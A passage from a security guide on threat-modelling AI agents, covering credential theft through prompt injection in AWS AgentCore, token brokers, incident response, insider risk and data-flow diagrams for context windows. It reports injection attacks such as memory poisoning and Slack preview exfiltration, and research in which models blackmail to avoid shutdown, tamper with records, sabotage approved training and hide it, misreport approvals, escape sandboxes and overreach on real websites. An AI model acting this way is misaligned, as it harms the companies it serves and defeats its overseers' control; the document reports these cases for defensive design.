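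The credentials also worked outside the platform, so the attack no longer depended on the model. The role's permissions determined how far the attack could spread, and the default role covered all AgentCore resources in the same AWS account and region. The researchers could download other agents' code, call internal agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored keys for connected services. If the role had covered only that agent, the same injection would have exposed only that agent's resources.

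The temporary credentials expired within hours, but an attacker could keep some control after that by altering other agents' long-term memory. The researchers added instructions to that memory for the agents to fetch further instructions from an outside address before each answer.

Zenity had reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved newly deployed agents to a stricter version of the credential service, which made the first step harder. AWS closed the first report as "informative" in April. Zenity found the role unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September AWS had narrowed it so that it no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS Secrets Manager.

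AWS does not consider any of this a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". AWS had published a warning that describes the default roles as "designed for development and testing purposes" and advises against using them in production. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that AWS added the warning after Unit 42's disclosure. AWS can fairly argue that customers are responsible for the roles they deploy. However, customers who don't read the documentation are likely to keep the default, and AWS evidently saw reason to reduce its permissions. A company that already uses AgentCore should inspect its existing roles, because a new default does not necessarily change roles created earlier.

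Removing the web-request tool would not have fully protected these credentials, because the researchers got the same result with a tool that runs system commands. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two separate vulnerabilities in AgentCore's development kit that could also let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials. In December, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026). Separate identities should make it easier to give each agent its own permissions, but somebody still has to limit those permissions to what the agent needs.

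The theft of the credential and its later use need separate entries in a threat model, as with the Salesforce token leaked through GitHub. A better-trained model might prevent the theft, but only a narrower role or a revoked credential limits what the thief can do afterwards.

### Brokers, short-lived tokens and sender-bound tokens

A credential broker is a service that stores long-lived credentials and supplies access only when a task needs it. The support agent's harness would request Salesforce access from the broker and receive a short-lived token, while the refresh token stayed with the broker. The company could then cut off new access in one place, and its configuration files would contain fewer credentials worth stealing.

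However, the broker becomes a more valuable target. Drift's store of customer tokens had this weakness, since a break-in at one company let attackers reach hundreds of others. A broker also can't withdraw a token by refusing to issue the next one, because, as OpenAI points out, tokens already issued remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them.

OpenAI recommends credentials that are limited to one task and one resource. In its design, the harness starts each piece of work with a task token, which records the agent, the person who made the request and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular resource and action. When an employee asks the support agent to look up a contract, for example, the credential might allow it to read that customer's Salesforce record for ten minutes. The provider has to support credentials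 this narrow. If Salesforce could issue only a token for reading all records, someone who stole it could still read any record for up to ten minutes.

A short credential lifetime is weak protection against an automated attacker. UNC6395 used a program to export the data, and a program can copy many records before a one-hour token expires. The temporary AgentCore credentials lasted long enough for the researchers to reach every agent in the region. A short lifetime also helps little if the thief has the refresh token.

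A sender-bound token works only for the client that received it. In one common design, the client signs a proof with a private key for each request, and the provider checks the proof against a key linked to the token. Someone who copies only the token can't use it. Winterford and colleagues, who work for Okta, describe sender-bound tokens and tokens that work only from a set range of network addresses. Okta sells identity software that can issue both kinds, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them.

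The Drift theft might have been much harder if Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own IP addresses. Of the 20 attacker addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. With that limit, Salesforce would have refused requests from those addresses. The attackers would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them.

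The three measures protect against different kinds of access.

| What the attacker can do | Credential broker | Short-lived token for one task | Sender-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a token from a log or file | Leaves fewer long-lived credentials to find | Limits how long the token works and what it opens | Makes the copy useless without the private key |
| Break into the store of tokens | Makes the loss larger if many customers share the broker | Helps little if refresh tokens are in the store | Helps if the private key is kept elsewhere |
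| Run commands on the agent's host | Lets staff cut off new tokens | Limits what each token opens | Helps little if the attacker can use the key from the host |
| Steer the agent with an injection | Doesn't help, because the agent asks for access as usual | Limits the harm to what the task allows | Doesn't help, because the request comes from the right client |

Of the three measures, only limiting each token to one task does much against prompt injection, because the injected agent makes the harmful call itself, using a genuine credential. A company that can't introduce all three at once therefore has a reason to start with these limits. Binding the token to its sender is more useful when the main worry is a break-in at a vendor.

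### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority, which invalidates its credentials, as separate operations because neither accomplishes the other. If the company shuts down the support agent, a thief with a copy of its Salesforce token can keep using the token. If the company revokes the token but leaves the agent running, the agent can still send out customer records it has already fetched through Gmail. It might also get a new Salesforce token from the broker.

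Vercel told customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting projects or accounts, because deleting a project removes Vercel's stored copy of a database password, but the database will still accept the password from anyone who has it.

Suppose Salesforce's log shows that someone has used the support agent's token from an unfamiliar address. OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For this agent, they could take the following order:

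1. **Pause the agent.** Staff stop the running task and any that are queued or scheduled, but keep the logs and the contents of the context window as evidence. This should take seconds. If it takes longer, a colleague should start on the next two steps without waiting.
2. **Block new tokens.** Staff disable the agent at the broker, or in the vendor's settings, so that nobody can use it to obtain replacements.
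3. **Revoke the existing tokens at the provider.** They begin with Salesforce, where the thief is active, and revoke both the refresh token and any access tokens. If the leak could have come from a shared token store, they do the same at Gmail, Slack and GitHub.
4. **Confirm that access has ended.** A member of staff checks that Salesforce refuses the old token and watches the log for further requests. Some systems accept an access token until it expires, even after the refresh token is gone. In that case the company may have to block the whole application.
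5. **Find out what the thief took.** Salesforce's logs may show which records left. Staff search those records for passwords and keys, and replace each one they find at the service it opens.
6. **Look for changes that outlast the token.** These could include altered customer records, new mail-forwarding rules, accounts the thief created and hostile entries in the agent's memory.
7. **Close the leak, then reconnect.** The company issues new credentials with fewer permissions only after it knows how the old ones escaped. Otherwise the thief may simply collect the new ones from the same place.

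Replacing passwords, which Google advised after the Drift theft, belongs in the fifth step and doesn't substitute for the third. Following this order also requires staff to know where to revoke each token and have permission to do it. OpenAI recommends practising with a simulated compromise before giving an agent broad autonomy. For the support agent, the exercise should include a weekend, when the only administrator who can revoke its Salesforce connection may be away.

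## When does an agent create insider risk?

Insider risk is the risk of harm through access that a company granted legitimately, even if nobody steals a credential. For agents, the term covers four cases that need different responses.

| Case | Who intends the harm | Whose account the provider's log shows | Evidence that identifies the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee misuses the agent | The employee | The employee's or the agent's, depending on the token | The employee's own request leads to the harmful action |
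| An employee connects an unapproved agent | Usually nobody | The employee's, often with an application's name | The application is not on the company's approved list |
| An outsider steers an agent that has inside access | The outsider | The employee's or the agent's | The request is honest, but text the agent read asks for the action |
| An agent exceeds its task with no attacker present | No person | The employee's or the agent's | Neither the request nor the text the agent read asks for the action |

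The account name in a log is weak evidence of who caused a harmful change. If the support agent uses an employee's OAuth token, Salesforce records that employee's name whether the employee asked for the change, a stranger's email prompted it, or the model made it without being asked. If the agent uses a service account, the log shows the agent's name but not who made the request. A manager relying on the log alone could discipline an employee for something an outsider did.

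The harness can keep better evidence by recording the employee's request, the text in the context window and every tool call. An investigator would read the request first, then search the emails, documents and tool descriptions for a planted instruction. If neither the request nor this material contains an instruction to take the action, the agent probably exceeded its task. This finding is the least certain of the four, because injected text can be invisible on the screen or may have entered the agent's memory weeks earlier.

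An agent's log can attribute a request to an employee who never made it. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes BodySnatcher, a flaw that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found in ServiceNow's AI platform. An attacker who knew only a user's email address could impersonate that user, even an administrator, and run agents with the victim's privileges. An investigator would have to check how the victim's session began.

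### Employees who misuse or add agents

A support employee who looks up a celebrity customer out of curiosity can do so with a single improper request. An employee can also spread misconduct over several requests that each resemble ordinary office work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a staged case of this second kind, with GPT-5.5 as an agent on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup.

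The company's files showed a $35,000 payment to the founder, and its lawyer had written in a note not to send investors any figures yet. The founder asked the agent to send the figures anyway, then to answer an investor's question briefly, and later to remove the payment from the asset file, saying it was outdated. The agent, GPT-5.5, did all three and refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

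The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each model. The agent tampered with company records in all 20 runs with DeepSeek V4, 13 with GPT-5.5, one with Claude Opus 4.8 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had refined the scenario against particular models, so these results don't give a fair ranking, but they do show that a company can't count on the model to refuse a dishonest employee.

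In other runs, GPT-5.5 instead overreached in acting against the founder. It passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues consider refusal safer, since a model may be wrong about a user's guilt. In a single session, an employee can misuse the agent and the agent can then overreach, so the threat model needs an entry for each.

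An employee who connects an unapproved agent usually wants to work faster, as the Vercel employee who granted "Allow All" permissions presumably did. The company has no harness log because somebody else runs the harness, but it can compare each provider's list of connected applications with its own list of approved agents. However, an agent that works through the employee's logged-in browser may need no new token, so the provider may see only an ordinary session. The company has to check the software and browser extensions on the employee's computer to find that agent.

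An unapproved agent can also fall into any of the other three cases, because "unapproved" describes only how it was introduced. An outsider can steer it, for example, and the company will have fewer records to help it work out what happened.

### One person's permissions, a whole channel's audience

An agent can also disclose data when it does exactly what somebody asked. Kolhe takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it works with the officer's permissions. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent reads the salary files, which the officer may open, and posts an answer that shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

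The analyst may have asked innocently or to find out salaries. Either way, the systems checked only whether the officer could read the files, not whether everyone in the channel could.

Under Kolhe's rule, the agent may disclose only what every recipient is allowed to read. If R(p) is the set of items person p may read, the agent may use only R(p₁) ∩ … ∩ R(pₙ) when answering recipients p₁ to pₙ. Suppose the fictional company's support manager is in a Slack channel with three other people and asks the support agent for the status of a customer whose contract is about to expire. The agent may use only items that all four people are allowed to read.

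| Item | Manager | Support employee | Engineer | Contractor | May the agent post it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's open support cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bug reports from a private repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The contract price | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The discount the company plans to offer | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The manager is allowed to read all four items but gets an answer about only one. If the contractor leaves the channel, the agent can also discuss the bugs. The agent can share only what the person with the least access is allowed to see, so in a company-wide channel it can say little that every employee couldn't already look up. The company can recover some of the lost usefulness by having the agent post the part everyone is allowed to see in the channel and send the rest to the manager privately.

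Kolhe wants the check to happen before retrieval, so that the agent never receives a token for the restricted files. A model can't repeat a salary it never received, whereas a filter on the finished answer has to recognise the salary in whatever form it appears. The method depends on accurate permissions, however. If somebody has shared the salary folder with the whole company by mistake, the intersection will include it. Kolhe develops products for Okta, which sells software of this kind.

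A message in a public Slack channel can reach more people than its current members, because anyone who joins later can read the history. The agent should therefore treat everyone who may join as a recipient. The agent can also reveal information without retrieving anything, if that information is already in its context window. This could happen if the manager discussed the discount with the agent privately and the harness carries that conversation into the channel.

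Slack's link previews can also expose data to people outside the company. In July 2025, according to Kolhe, the researcher Johann Rehberger found that a prompt injection could make an agent using Anthropic's Slack MCP server post a URL containing private data. Slack then fetched that URL to build a preview, which sent the data to the attacker. Anthropic withdrew the server instead of fixing it. In the support agent's threat model, nothing can leave through Slack, which is true only if the company has prevented such previews.

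### Experiments with agents that act against their company

The fourth case became a serious research subject in 2025, when Anthropic tested models in a simulated company and called the resulting misconduct agentic misalignment. The Jerusalem Post describes a run in which Claude Opus 4 learned from internal emails that the company planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Blackmail and other insider-style misconduct appeared in as many as 96 percent of tested scenarios. Such misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

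Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes the blackmail threats to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival, and says newer models no longer make them. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests caution about such improvements. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent.

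The 2026 experiments by Lynch and colleagues include misconduct that would be harder to notice than blackmail. In one scenario, a research agent objected to a training experiment that its team had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In the run described most fully, it reported a successful experiment and admitted interfering only when the project lead asked direct questions. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly always told the team.

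A company can't establish that an agent stayed within its task from the agent's own summary of its work or from an approval record the agent can edit. In a related simulation, Gemini deployed unauthorised security procedures and falsely named a manager as the approver.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described overreach by Claude models outside a simulation. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

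The best-documented case began when Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 poorly limited instructions to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying anything, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July, the model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip about a possible sighting. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

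*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) also reports a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A company would have to respond differently to the two incidents. The police tip exposed a gap in a list of prohibitions. The support agent's instructions could have a similar gap if they forbade deleting customer records but didn't mention closing support cases. With the government forms, the model overstepped a limit it should have observed, so a better-worded rule may not be enough to prevent that kind of failure.

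The most serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a challenge in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. This result can't be used to estimate the failure rate of an agent that a company connects to Gmail and Salesforce, because the company doesn't ask that agent to attack a network.

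### Figures from a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's November results from a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

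Later that month, Anthropic described Siren, its test for sandbox escape. Each model gets a routine task that something outside its sandbox would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The prompts may stress urgency, but they never give the model permission to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox around the first protects real systems.

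Siren distinguishes three outcomes: the model reaches or tries to reach outside its boundary, it uses what it finds there, or it does so without reasonable authorisation. The 3.1 and 39 percent figures appear to describe the second. By the third and strictest measure, 杨 reports rates of 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached or tried to reach outside the boundary in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios.

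The support agent could be in the same position if it were denied access to a Salesforce record and then found an administrator's key while searching the code. A model like Mythos 5.2 probably wouldn't use the key, but it might already have read the key into its context window, where a prompt injection could exploit it.

When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules and told the models to stop and report a missing permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent. By contrast, a written warning had hardly protected the small Qwen model against injection. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the difference is that nobody in Siren was writing text to defeat the instructions.

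### From staged tests to deployed agents

A staged test can show that a model is capable of a kind of misconduct, and it can compare two models under the same conditions, so Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5 is informative. But the rates don't carry over to a company's own agent, which could misbehave more or less often than they suggest.

The scenarios probably make misconduct look more common than it is. Siren gives the agent an opportunity for misconduct every time and runs without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Lynch and colleagues rewrote their scenarios in a deliberate search for failures. In ordinary work, an agent may go weeks without finding a stray administrator's key.

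Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's review linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not estimate how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct the results for it.

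An agent can also be dangerous when it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives quotes the company's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that its next step would be an attack if its environment were real. The model then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". That belief doesn't fully explain its conduct, since Anthropic found that the model still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make the setting look more real.

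Anthropic found a much lower rate when it monitored actual use of Mythos 5.1, with overreaching actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). That could still mean nearly 100 in a million, and a long task can take hundreds of completions. The figure also omits anything the monitors missed. A company would learn more about its own risk by recording how often its agent is denied permission and what it does next.

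### How far the comparison with employees goes

Much of what companies have learned about human insiders applies to agents. Least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a job requires, protects against harm whatever its cause. If the support agent can't read the planned discount, it can't disclose it, whether a curious employee asks for it, an outsider emails instructions to reveal it, or the model makes a mistake.

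An agent with restricted access can still act through an employee who has more access, as one of the scenarios by Lynch and colleagues shows. Claude Opus 4.5, in the role of an assistant at an AI company, believed that the company was publishing a misleading safety result. The company's systems blocked the agent's email to outside auditors and did not let it post in a channel shared with other companies. The agent then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a message, which the employee posted.

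Separation of duties, which requires two people to complete a sensitive action, also applies to agents. If the support agent drafts a refund, someone else should approve it. A second agent may be a poor choice of approver because it can have the same tendencies as the first.

Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. In every transcript, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no. When told that this answer would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6 percent of calls. With the consequence reversed, it answered wrongly in 16.7 percent. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would behave when checking refunds. It is still a good reason to have a person or a fixed rule give the final approval.

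Logs can be more informative for agents than for people, because the harness can record every tool call and often the model's written reasoning. Lynch and colleagues treat that reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the action. Logs also help only if someone reads them. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

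The comparison is weaker for motive. Programmes for detecting human insiders look for grudges, debts or plans to join a competitor. These signs remain useful for detecting an employee who misuses an agent, but they don't help with an agent that exceeds its task. In the overreach that Anthropic's monitors found, Mythos 5.1 was trying to finish the user's work. A blocked task is therefore a more useful warning sign for an agent, particularly if the agent tries another route after a provider has refused access.

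Deterrence works less well on agents than on employees, because an agent has no salary to lose and can't be prosecuted. In the 2025 experiments, the prospect of replacement made misconduct more likely, so a threat in the agent's instructions could backfire. Penalties can still deter the employees who direct agents or connect them without approval.

An agent's speed leaves less time to catch misuse. A person copying customer records by hand may need days, so a weekly review has some chance of catching the theft early. An agent can export the same records before anyone opens an alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for its own tests that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could reserve this kind of check for actions that staff can't undo, such as sending mail outside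 the company, and review the agent's other work afterwards.

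## How does a data-flow diagram show data an agent holds only briefly?

Transient third-party data is data that an agent fetches from a provider for one task and that nobody means to keep. Copies often remain anyway. For example, a log that helps a company investigate its agent also holds copies of the emails and customer records the agent read. The company's data-flow diagram may show neither those copies nor the short time when the agent held the originals.

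### How an email drops out of the drawing

If a designer draws only files and databases as data stores, the customer's email appears as just an arrow from Gmail to the harness, and the agent's summary appears as another arrow to Slack. The diagram does not show that the harness held the full text of the email, sent it to the model provider several times and wrote it to a log.

This omission does little harm in conventional software. A program that moves orders from a web form to a database holds each order in memory for a moment and handles it the same way whatever the customer typed in the comments field. But the support agent's email can affect what the agent does next, including what it does with text from other providers.

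The STRIDE checklist covers only the elements in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out the context window, a team applying STRIDE won't ask who can write to it, who receives its contents, or whether one very long email could fill it.

### The context window as a store

The diagram should show the context window as a data store, with its lifetime beside its name and a trust boundary around it. Only the harness process reads from or writes to the window, but the text it writes comes from many sources: the company that wrote the instructions, the employee who made the request, the people who wrote the tool descriptions, and anyone who sent an email the agent fetched.

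Some published guidance supports this treatment. In *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Schneider divides an agent into five zones and puts the conversation context in the same zone as long-term storage. Schneider treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary and criticises drawings that omit these boundaries as optimistic component diagrams. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes the software that assembles the prompt as "a first-class security boundary" because unexamined assumptions about trust build up there.

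The boundary goes around the whole window, since the model can't reliably keep the items inside it apart. The team therefore has to assume that anything leaving the window may contain data from every item in it, and that anyone who wrote one of the items may have influenced it. Suppose the window holds n items. Item i has sensitivity sᵢ, a set of possible writers Wᵢ and a set of permitted readers Rᵢ. Each output then gets these labels:

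- sensitivity: max(s₁, …, sₙ)
- possible writers: W₁ ∪ … ∪ Wₙ
- permitted readers: R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

If the context window holds a stranger's email and a contract price, the agent's Slack post may reveal the price, and the stranger's email may have influenced the wording, even if the employee asked only for a summary of the complaint. Some systems track such labels automatically, but a team can also work them out by hand on the diagram. The labels are deliberately conservative, so once the agent has read one restricted item, everything it writes for the rest of the task counts as restricted. The team can lower a label only where something other than the model checks the output, such as a person who reads the post before it goes out.

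A boundary on the diagram shows where the company needs a check, but the team still has to find out whether one exists. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined agents that run on a user's own computer. Every stage of such an agent has all the privileges of the person who started the agent, so no internal barrier contains a fault in one stage. The same may be true of a company's harness.

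Programs hold data briefly in many places, and drawing all of them would make the diagram unreadable. A sensible limit is to draw a short-lived store only if it mixes text from people the company trusts to different degrees and the system acts on the result. An agent's context window meets both conditions, so this rule adds one symbol for each agent. The rule leaves out the memory that holds an email while the connector decrypts it, which meets neither condition.

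### Where copies remain

Emptying the context window doesn't remove the copies that the harness and other systems made during the task.

| Place | How the text gets there |
|---|---|
| Model provider's logs | The harness sends the whole window with every call to the model, and the provider may record the call |
| Traces, which are step-by-step records of a task | The harness or a monitoring product saves each prompt, tool call and tool result |
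| Caches | The harness saves a tool's answer so that it needn't fetch it again |
| Agent memory | The harness saves a fact or a summary for later tasks |
| Search indexes | Software splits documents into fragments and stores them in a searchable form |
| Sandbox files | The agent saves an attachment on the machine where its tools run |
| Records in another provider | The agent posts a message, sends a reply or updates a customer record |

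Google warns that application logs may store entire interactions, including the data that tools retrieved. Its map of agent risks also includes auxiliary models, such as safety classifiers. If another company runs the classifier, that company also receives the text, so the diagram needs to show that company separately.

Many of these copies exist for good reasons. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context so investigators can trace an action to its cause. In *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, Slack's Kemple recommends that an agent keep a running summary of each conversation, because refetching the whole thread for every new message is slow and expensive. The application stores the summary under the thread's timestamp and updates it when a message arrives. However, the summary can still contain a customer's details after staff have deleted the original message.

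Copies in memory and caches can also influence later tasks. In Schneider's example, a summary from one user's Tuesday session becomes context for another user on Friday. If a stranger's email shaped the summary, the stranger can influence a task that doesn't involve the email. Microsoft's guidance on AI memory (2026) recommends saving an entry only if it reflects what the user legitimately wants, and recording where it came from. It also recommends controlling access to memory with deterministic software rather than an instruction to the model. Under these rules, the support agent's harness could refuse to save a "customer preference" whose only source was an incoming email.

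Logs are a harder choice, because investigators need the same text that makes a log dangerous to keep. The company could keep the list of tool calls and message identifiers for a long time and delete the full text sooner. An investigator could then use an identifier to find the original email in Gmail, unless somebody had deleted it. But deleting the full text very soon would destroy evidence. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents on real websites went unnoticed for about three months, so a log that kept text for 30 days would no longer have shown what the model had read.

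### Eight labels for each flow

An arrow marked "email" leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know. Eight labels cover the important questions.

| Label | What the team records | Entry for the email that Gmail returns |
|---|---|---|
| Source provider | The service the data came from | Gmail |
| Owner | The person or organisation the data belongs to | The customer |
| Sensitivity | How much harm a leak would do | Confidential, and possibly worse if the customer included a password |
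| Possible writers | Everyone who could have put text into it | Anyone with an email address |
| Purpose | The task that justifies fetching it | To summarise a complaint for the support team |
| Recipients | Every person, company and system that receives it | The harness, the model provider, and staff who can open the traces |
| Lifetime | How long each copy lasts | 40 seconds in the context window, and longer elsewhere |
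| Deletion trigger | The event that removes it | The end of the task, for the context window |

The owner of the data and the people who could have written it are often different. For example, customers write some of the cases in a company's Salesforce records. An email's sender may not have written all of its text either, because a trusted colleague can quote a stranger's message in full.

The purpose label helps a team notice when it reuses data. If developers later use the customer's complaint to improve the agent's instructions, the data has a second purpose. Google's policy for applications that use Workspace data requires developers to tell users about both purposes.

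Slack already enforces part of the recipients label. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, when someone calls an agent from a public channel, the agent gets search results only from public channels, even if that person can read private ones. In a private channel, the agent gets results from that channel and public channels. In a channel shared with another company, it gets results only from that channel. These limits keep private Slack messages out of the context window when the wrong people would see the answer. They don't affect Salesforce data, so the agent could still post a contract price in a public channel.

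A data-flow diagram that gives a lifetime for data is incomplete unless it also shows what triggers deletion. Most systems delete data when a timer runs out, which doesn't help a customer who asks for deletion today.

### A task that lasts 40 seconds

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to post a summary of a new email complaint in the support team's Slack channel and to say whether the customer's contract includes priority help. The agent finds the email, looks up the customer in Salesforce, posts the summary and reports that it has finished. In the text diagram below, square brackets mark outside parties, round brackets mark processes, and equals signs mark data stores.

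```
[Customer]        --1 complaint---------->  [Gmail]
[Employee]        --2 request------------>  (Harness)
[Gmail]           --3 complaint text----->  (Harness)
[Salesforce]      --4 customer record---->  (Harness)

. . . . . . . . . . trust boundary . . . . . . . . . . .
(Harness)  <-- writes and reads -->  =Context window, 40 s=
. . . . . . . . . . trust boundary . . . . . . . . . . .

(Harness)         --5 whole window------->  [Model provider]
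[Model provider]  --6 calls and text----->  (Harness)
(Harness)         --7 summary------------>  [Slack]
(Harness)         --8 every step--------->  =Trace log=
(Harness)         --9 one-line note------>  =Agent memory=
```

Every arrow between the harness and an outside party also crosses a trust boundary. The drawing leaves out the search requests to Gmail and Salesforce for brevity, but a full diagram needs them because a search request can itself contain a customer's name.

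The table labels each flow. "Restricted" is the highest of three levels, above "confidential" and "internal".

| Flow | Data and owner | Sensitivity | Possible writers | Purpose | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer to Gmail | Complaint; the customer | Confidential | Anyone with an email address | To ask for help | Staff who can read the support inbox |
| 2. Employee to harness | Request; the company | Internal | The employee | To start the task | The harness |
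| 3. Gmail to harness | Complaint text; the customer | Confidential | Anyone with an email address | To summarise the complaint | The harness |
| 4. Salesforce to harness | Contract and past cases; the company and the customer | Restricted | Staff, and customers through case text | To check the level of support | The harness |
| 5. Harness to model provider | The whole window; everyone above | Restricted | Everyone above, and the authors of tool descriptions | To choose the next step | The model provider |
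| 6. Model provider to harness | Tool calls and draft text; everyone above | Restricted | As for flow 5 | To carry out the task | The harness |
| 7. Harness to Slack | Summary; the company and the customer | Restricted until someone checks it | As for flow 5 | To inform the team | Everyone who can read the channel |
| 8. Harness to trace log | Every step; everyone above | Restricted | As for flow 5 | To investigate faults | Staff and vendors with access to the log |
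| 9. Harness to agent memory | A note about the customer; the company and the customer | Restricted until someone checks it | As for flow 5 | To help with later tasks | Later tasks and the people who start them |

From the fifth flow on, the labels change to show that every flow is restricted and that a stranger could have influenced it. The support team sees a Slack post from the company's own agent, which looks more trustworthy than an email from an unknown sender, even though the email may have shaped the post.

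The agent calls the model four times: to search Gmail, to look up the customer, to post the summary and to write its final report. The email is in the context window for the last three calls, and the Salesforce record is there for the last two. If the model provider logs each call separately, its logs will contain three copies of the email and two copies of the Salesforce record from this one task.

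The next table follows the copies. All its retention periods are invented for illustration, and the task starts at 10:00 on 2 March.

| Copy | Invented retention period | Deletion date | Deletion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 40 seconds | 2 March, 40 seconds after 10:00 | End of the task |
| Cached Salesforce record | 24 hours | 3 March | Timer |
| Email attachment in the sandbox | 7 days | 9 March | Clean-up program |
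| Model provider's log | 30 days | 1 April | Timer |
| Trace log | 90 days | 31 May | Timer |
| Last backup of the trace log | 35 days after the log entry expires | 5 July | Timer |
| Slack post | 365 days | 2 March of the next year | Timer |
| Note in agent memory | No limit | None | A person deletes it |

If the customer asks the company on 10 April to delete the complaint, staff can remove the email from Gmail that day. The full text stays in the trace log until 31 May and in a backup until July. The summary stays in Slack, and the note stays in the agent's memory until somebody thinks to delete it. Deleting the email does not trigger the deletion of any of these copies. The company could add such a trigger by storing the Gmail message identifier with each copy, so that a program can find them all when staff delete the email.

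On average, a store holds data from λ × T tasks, where λ is the number of tasks a day and T is the retention period in days. Comparing this number across stores shows where most of the data is at any time. Suppose the agent performs 200 such tasks a day, spread evenly. With these invented figures, the context window (40 seconds) holds data from 200 × 40 ÷ 86,400 tasks, or about 0.09. The model provider's log (30 days) holds data from 6,000 tasks, and the trace log (90 days) holds data from 18,000.

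An intruder who read the harness's working memory at a random moment would therefore usually find no customer data, but the trace log would give them three months of it, including any passwords customers had typed into their emails. Revoking the agent's tokens would not stop the intruder, because reading the log doesn't require them. A team that drew only the four providers as data stores would have left the log unprotected.

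### The same task in three published models

Published models of agents differ in how much of this task they would bring to a reviewer's attention.

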